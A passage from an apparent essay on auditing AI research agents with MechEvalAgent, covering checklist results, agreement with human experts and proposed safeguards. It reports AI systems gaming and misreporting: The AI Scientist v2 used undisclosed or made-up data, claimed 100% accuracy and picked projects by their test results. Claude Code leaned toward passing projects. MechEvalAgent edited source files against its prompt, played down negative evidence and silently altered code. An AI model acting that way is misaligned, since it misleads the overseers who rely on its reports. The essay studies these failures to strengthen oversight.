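The project with −4.2% retention shows why the second step needs more than one comparison. The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so the project passed the check of plan against code, but it failed the check of results against conclusions.

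### A correlation from 20 examples

The rerun in the third step exposed a problem in a project on acronyms, where the target model completes phrases such as "Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO". The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, a difference of more than 8%, and found the discrepancy in all three of its runs.

The cause was a loop over `examples[:20]`, which uses only the first 20 examples. The agent had not disclosed or justified this choice, and the project's human reviewer found no problem. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset.

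The agent gained nothing by using the subset, since the full dataset gave a better result. More seriously, 20 examples are too few to measure a correlation precisely. If each example contributes one data point and the true correlation is 0.72, then by a standard approximation 95% of samples of 20 would have correlations between about 0.41 and 0.88. An error bar would have shown readers that the second decimal place meant little.

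Other research agents have also used undisclosed subsets, sometimes to their advantage. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two systems that automate research from the first idea to the finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model evaluated on those labels should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. In 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used a subset or made up its own dataset, and in 3 of those 5 it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data.

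### Results for 30 projects

The February 2026 study audited ten agent replications of published work, ten agent projects on open-ended questions and ten human-written code repositories. At least one reproducibility item failed in 93.3% of the projects and at least one coherence item in 80%, but only 10% had a generalizability failure. These totals combine serious problems with minor ones, as the individual items show:

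| Checklist item | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 1 of 30 |
| The code includes every step of the final plan | 7 of 30 |
| The report justifies its main choices and conclusions | 7 of 30 |
| The report gives error bars or statistical tests | 24 of 30 |
| The code runs without errors | 22 of 30 |
| The code computes what it is supposed to | 20 of 30 |
| The code contains no redundant blocks | 19 of 30 |
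| Repeated numbers are within 5% of the originals | 11 of 30 |
| Repeated conclusions match the originals | 1 of 30 |

The 24 projects without adequate statistics account for the whole 80% coherence figure, since 24 is 80% of 30. Missing error bars weaken a report but don't make it false. Only the Mary and John project above drew conclusions that contradicted its recorded results.

Despite the 93.3%, MechEvalAgent reached a different conclusion for only one project when it repeated the experiments. It checks the code block by block, so the figure includes early errors that the research agents often fixed in a later block. The 20 projects with incorrect computations are more worrying, because their code could run and still not measure what the report describes.

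Human research did only slightly better than the agents' projects:

| | Agent replications | Open-ended agent projects | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects without adequate statistics | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and humans | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human audit | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

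One published repository lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. All the generalizability failures were in human repositories, partly because their code often suited only one type of model. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

### Agreement with human experts

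According to the paper, human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. The averages in the paper's charts imply that it found 69 of 86 human-identified failures and 68 that the humans had missed. The difference may come from different ways of combining MechEvalAgent's three runs.

The Chicago researchers also tested two weaker versions of the auditor. One read only the report, and the other could read all the files but not run the code.

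| Agreement with human experts | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MechEvalAgent | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| All files, but no execution | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |

The report-only version averaged about 45% and did nearly as well as the full version on coherence. But it passed every project on whether the code followed the plan, while the full version failed seven. An auditor that reads only the report therefore misses the mismatches between plan and code. On the other two dimensions, both weaker versions failed far too many items.

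Agreement above 80% is weak evidence that MechEvalAgent can find problems, because the humans passed most items. By the charts' figures, they marked about 42 of roughly 300 reproducibility items as failures, so an auditor that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, more than MechEvalAgent's 80.6%. A better measure of its usefulness is the share of human-identified failures it found, which was 67 of 87, or 77%.

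Some of the extra failures, such as the acronym correlation, were real problems that the humans had missed. The failures for redundant code are less clear. MechEvalAgent failed 19 projects on this item but agreed with the experts on it only 30% to 40% of the time. Research agents often copy a block of code to run it on new inputs, which MechEvalAgent counted as redundant and the humans didn't.

The humans also made some useful finds. One noticed that a reported effect of +0.13 for a neuron in a multilingual project came from a single translation task, although the report presented it as an average over several. But in a project on uncertainty, a human criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switches models only if the first one fails to load.

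The three experts who provided the human reference co-wrote the paper. Only one of them reviewed each project, so the study couldn't measure how often two humans would have agreed. They also rated MechEvalAgent's verdicts and reasons, averaging at least 4.5 out of 5 on every item, including redundancy, where they usually disagreed with its verdict. They may have changed their minds after reading its reasons or rated generously.

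Another problem is the rule for combining runs. MechEvalAgent audits each project three times, and an item fails if any one of the three runs fails it. Ten reproducibility items apply to every project, which gives 30 chances for a mistaken failure. If each had a 2% chance of occurring, independently of the others, a faultless project would still fail at least one item with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

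or about 45%. The 2% is only an illustration. The rule also has a benefit, because Claude Code was reluctant to give negative feedback and tended to exploit ambiguities in the checklist to pass a project. With a majority vote instead, agreement with the humans rose to 89.4%. Missing statistics remained the most common failure, again at 80%.

### Safeguards

An audit can detect a mismatch after the project is finished. Other safeguards would prevent mismatches or make them easier to notice, but researchers have measured the effects of only some of these safeguards.

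HyVE writes its validation plan before the intervention code. MechEvalAgent compares the code with the "final version" of the plan, which an agent could have edited after seeing the results. An agent that planned an interchange intervention, got a bad result and rewrote the plan around an ablation could pass. Saving a copy of the original plan that the agent can't edit would expose the change. Bai, Holtzman and Tan recommend that agents keep a record of how their plans evolve, but neither they nor Khan and colleagues measure whether committing to a plan before seeing the results makes the conclusions more accurate.

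An agent can also have good reasons to change its plan, such as a bug or an unexpected result that deserves a follow-up. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that automated checks for preregistration, reproducibility and similar signs of credibility can help human reviewers, but that relying on them alone to filter out bad science is counterproductive. Reviewers should therefore ask why the plan changed rather than automatically reject the report.

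**Linking each subclaim to a test.** The report could include a table with one row for each subclaim, pointing to the code that tests it and the saved output. For the planned ablation of the head in the running-fraction model, the table would be:

| Subclaim | Test in the code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the head's output | Mean ablation | Tested |
| The head reads the first MLP's marks | None | Untested |
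| The head gives every position equal weight | None | Untested |
| The head writes the running average | None | Untested |

If the report listed each subclaim in a table with its test, a single ablation could no longer appear to support the whole explanation, and an auditor could check that each listed test exists. The closest item in MechEvalAgent's checklist is whether tests confirm the proposed function of every component, and 2 of the 20 agent projects failed it. Because that item covers components rather than subclaims, a head with one tested subclaim and three untested ones might still pass. The table is only a proposal, and its benefit has not been measured.

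HyVE uses the same backbone model to propose a hypothesis, design the test and give the verdict. A second agent could design the test without seeing the first agent's preferred result. POPPER provides some evidence that separation helps, because it accepted far more false hypotheses without its separate check on each test's relevance. The Chicago study measured the value of running the code, but not of using a separate agent.

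Running the replicator in a new session only partly isolates it. MechEvalAgent's replicator has no access to the report, but it may have memorized the published paper, and all ten agent replications concern known results. MechEvalAgent looks for signs of memorization, but Haklay and colleagues found that such signs are easy to miss without a dedicated test.

Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed experiments visible, but they didn't test the effect of doing so. The best measurement comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, where logs and code helped a language model detect selective reporting. Across all four kinds of methodological problem in that study, having the logs and code raised the model's accuracy from 51% to 74%.

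The same researchers also showed why discarded runs matter. They gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and let it choose one to develop or report. When the candidate with the worst training and validation results also had the worst test results, the system never chose it. When the researchers reversed the test results so that this candidate had the best ones, the system chose it 49% of the time. Readers of a paper that contained only the chosen project could not tell that the system had used the test set to choose it.

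### Deliberately false explanations

Researchers could measure how often an agent supports false explanations by giving it a mix of explanations they know to be true or false. AgenticInterpBench would suit this because its components have known roles. HyVE normally generates its own hypotheses, but researchers could skip that stage and give it an explanation to validate.

The false explanations should vary in difficulty. An easy one might describe the head in the running-fraction model as a spam detector. A harder one would change a single subclaim, such as by claiming that the head gives each "x" triple weight. An agent that rejects the first but accepts the second is probably testing only whether the head is related to "x". The second explanation would pass the planned mean ablation, as the earlier comparison of the two heads showed.

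Each control must also predict a different result from the true explanation for at least one intervention. "The MLP marks every token except x" would be a poor control, since swaps can't distinguish it from the MLP's true role. Researchers could first run both explanations as programs to find an input on which they differ. The agent shouldn't know how many explanations are false, since what an agent expects to find can affect its verdicts.

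A small set of controls gives only a rough estimate. If the agent accepts none of n independent false explanations, the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 controls, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. One control for each of the benchmark's 163 components would lower that limit to 1.8%. Even then, the result would apply only to false explanations of similar difficulty.

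As a control, Jing Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, and their observational test rejected these labels. The shuffled data used to test POPPER serves a similar purpose for statistical hypotheses. Khan and colleagues' main experiments don't include deliberately false explanations, which test whether an experiment can reject a wrong claim. Control patches complement such tests by checking that the intervention code works.

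### Who checks the auditor

MechEvalAgent made some of the mistakes it was built to find. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade edits. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally ran only certain functions or changed the copy without saying so. It sometimes marked a bug fix as redundant even though it acknowledged the fix in its stated reason.

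The Chicago researchers responded with stricter prompts, limits on file access and version control that reveals any edits. *The Story is Not the Science* reports that the stricter prompts nearly eliminated the edits and biased judgements, but altered code remained a problem. File restrictions are more dependable than prompts because they work even when the auditor ignores its instructions.

Some of the auditor's tests are also too easy to pass. To check whether a finding applies to a new model, MechEvalAgent might confirm only that the early layers have a similar general function, which the human experts considered insufficient. A finding needs only one successful example to pass, so the low rate of generalizability failures is weak evidence that the findings generalize.

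Tan acknowledged in his talk that the group didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. The later comparison with human experts partly addresses this, but it can't detect problems that both the agent and the experts miss. A second auditor built on a different model could catch some errors, and Khan and colleagues took a similar precaution by using the lower of two models' scores. But two models can still miss the same problems, and adding auditors doesn't reveal how many problems they all missed.

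Researchers could directly measure how well MechEvalAgent detects errors by planting some. They could take a project that they had checked carefully, delete an ablation from its code and leave the claim about it in the report. Other copies could contain an undisclosed subset or a validation function that only checks a list. The share of planted errors that MechEvalAgent found would be its detection rate, and its verdicts on unaltered copies would show how often it raises false alarms. Human reviewers could audit the same copies to test how reliable the human reference is.
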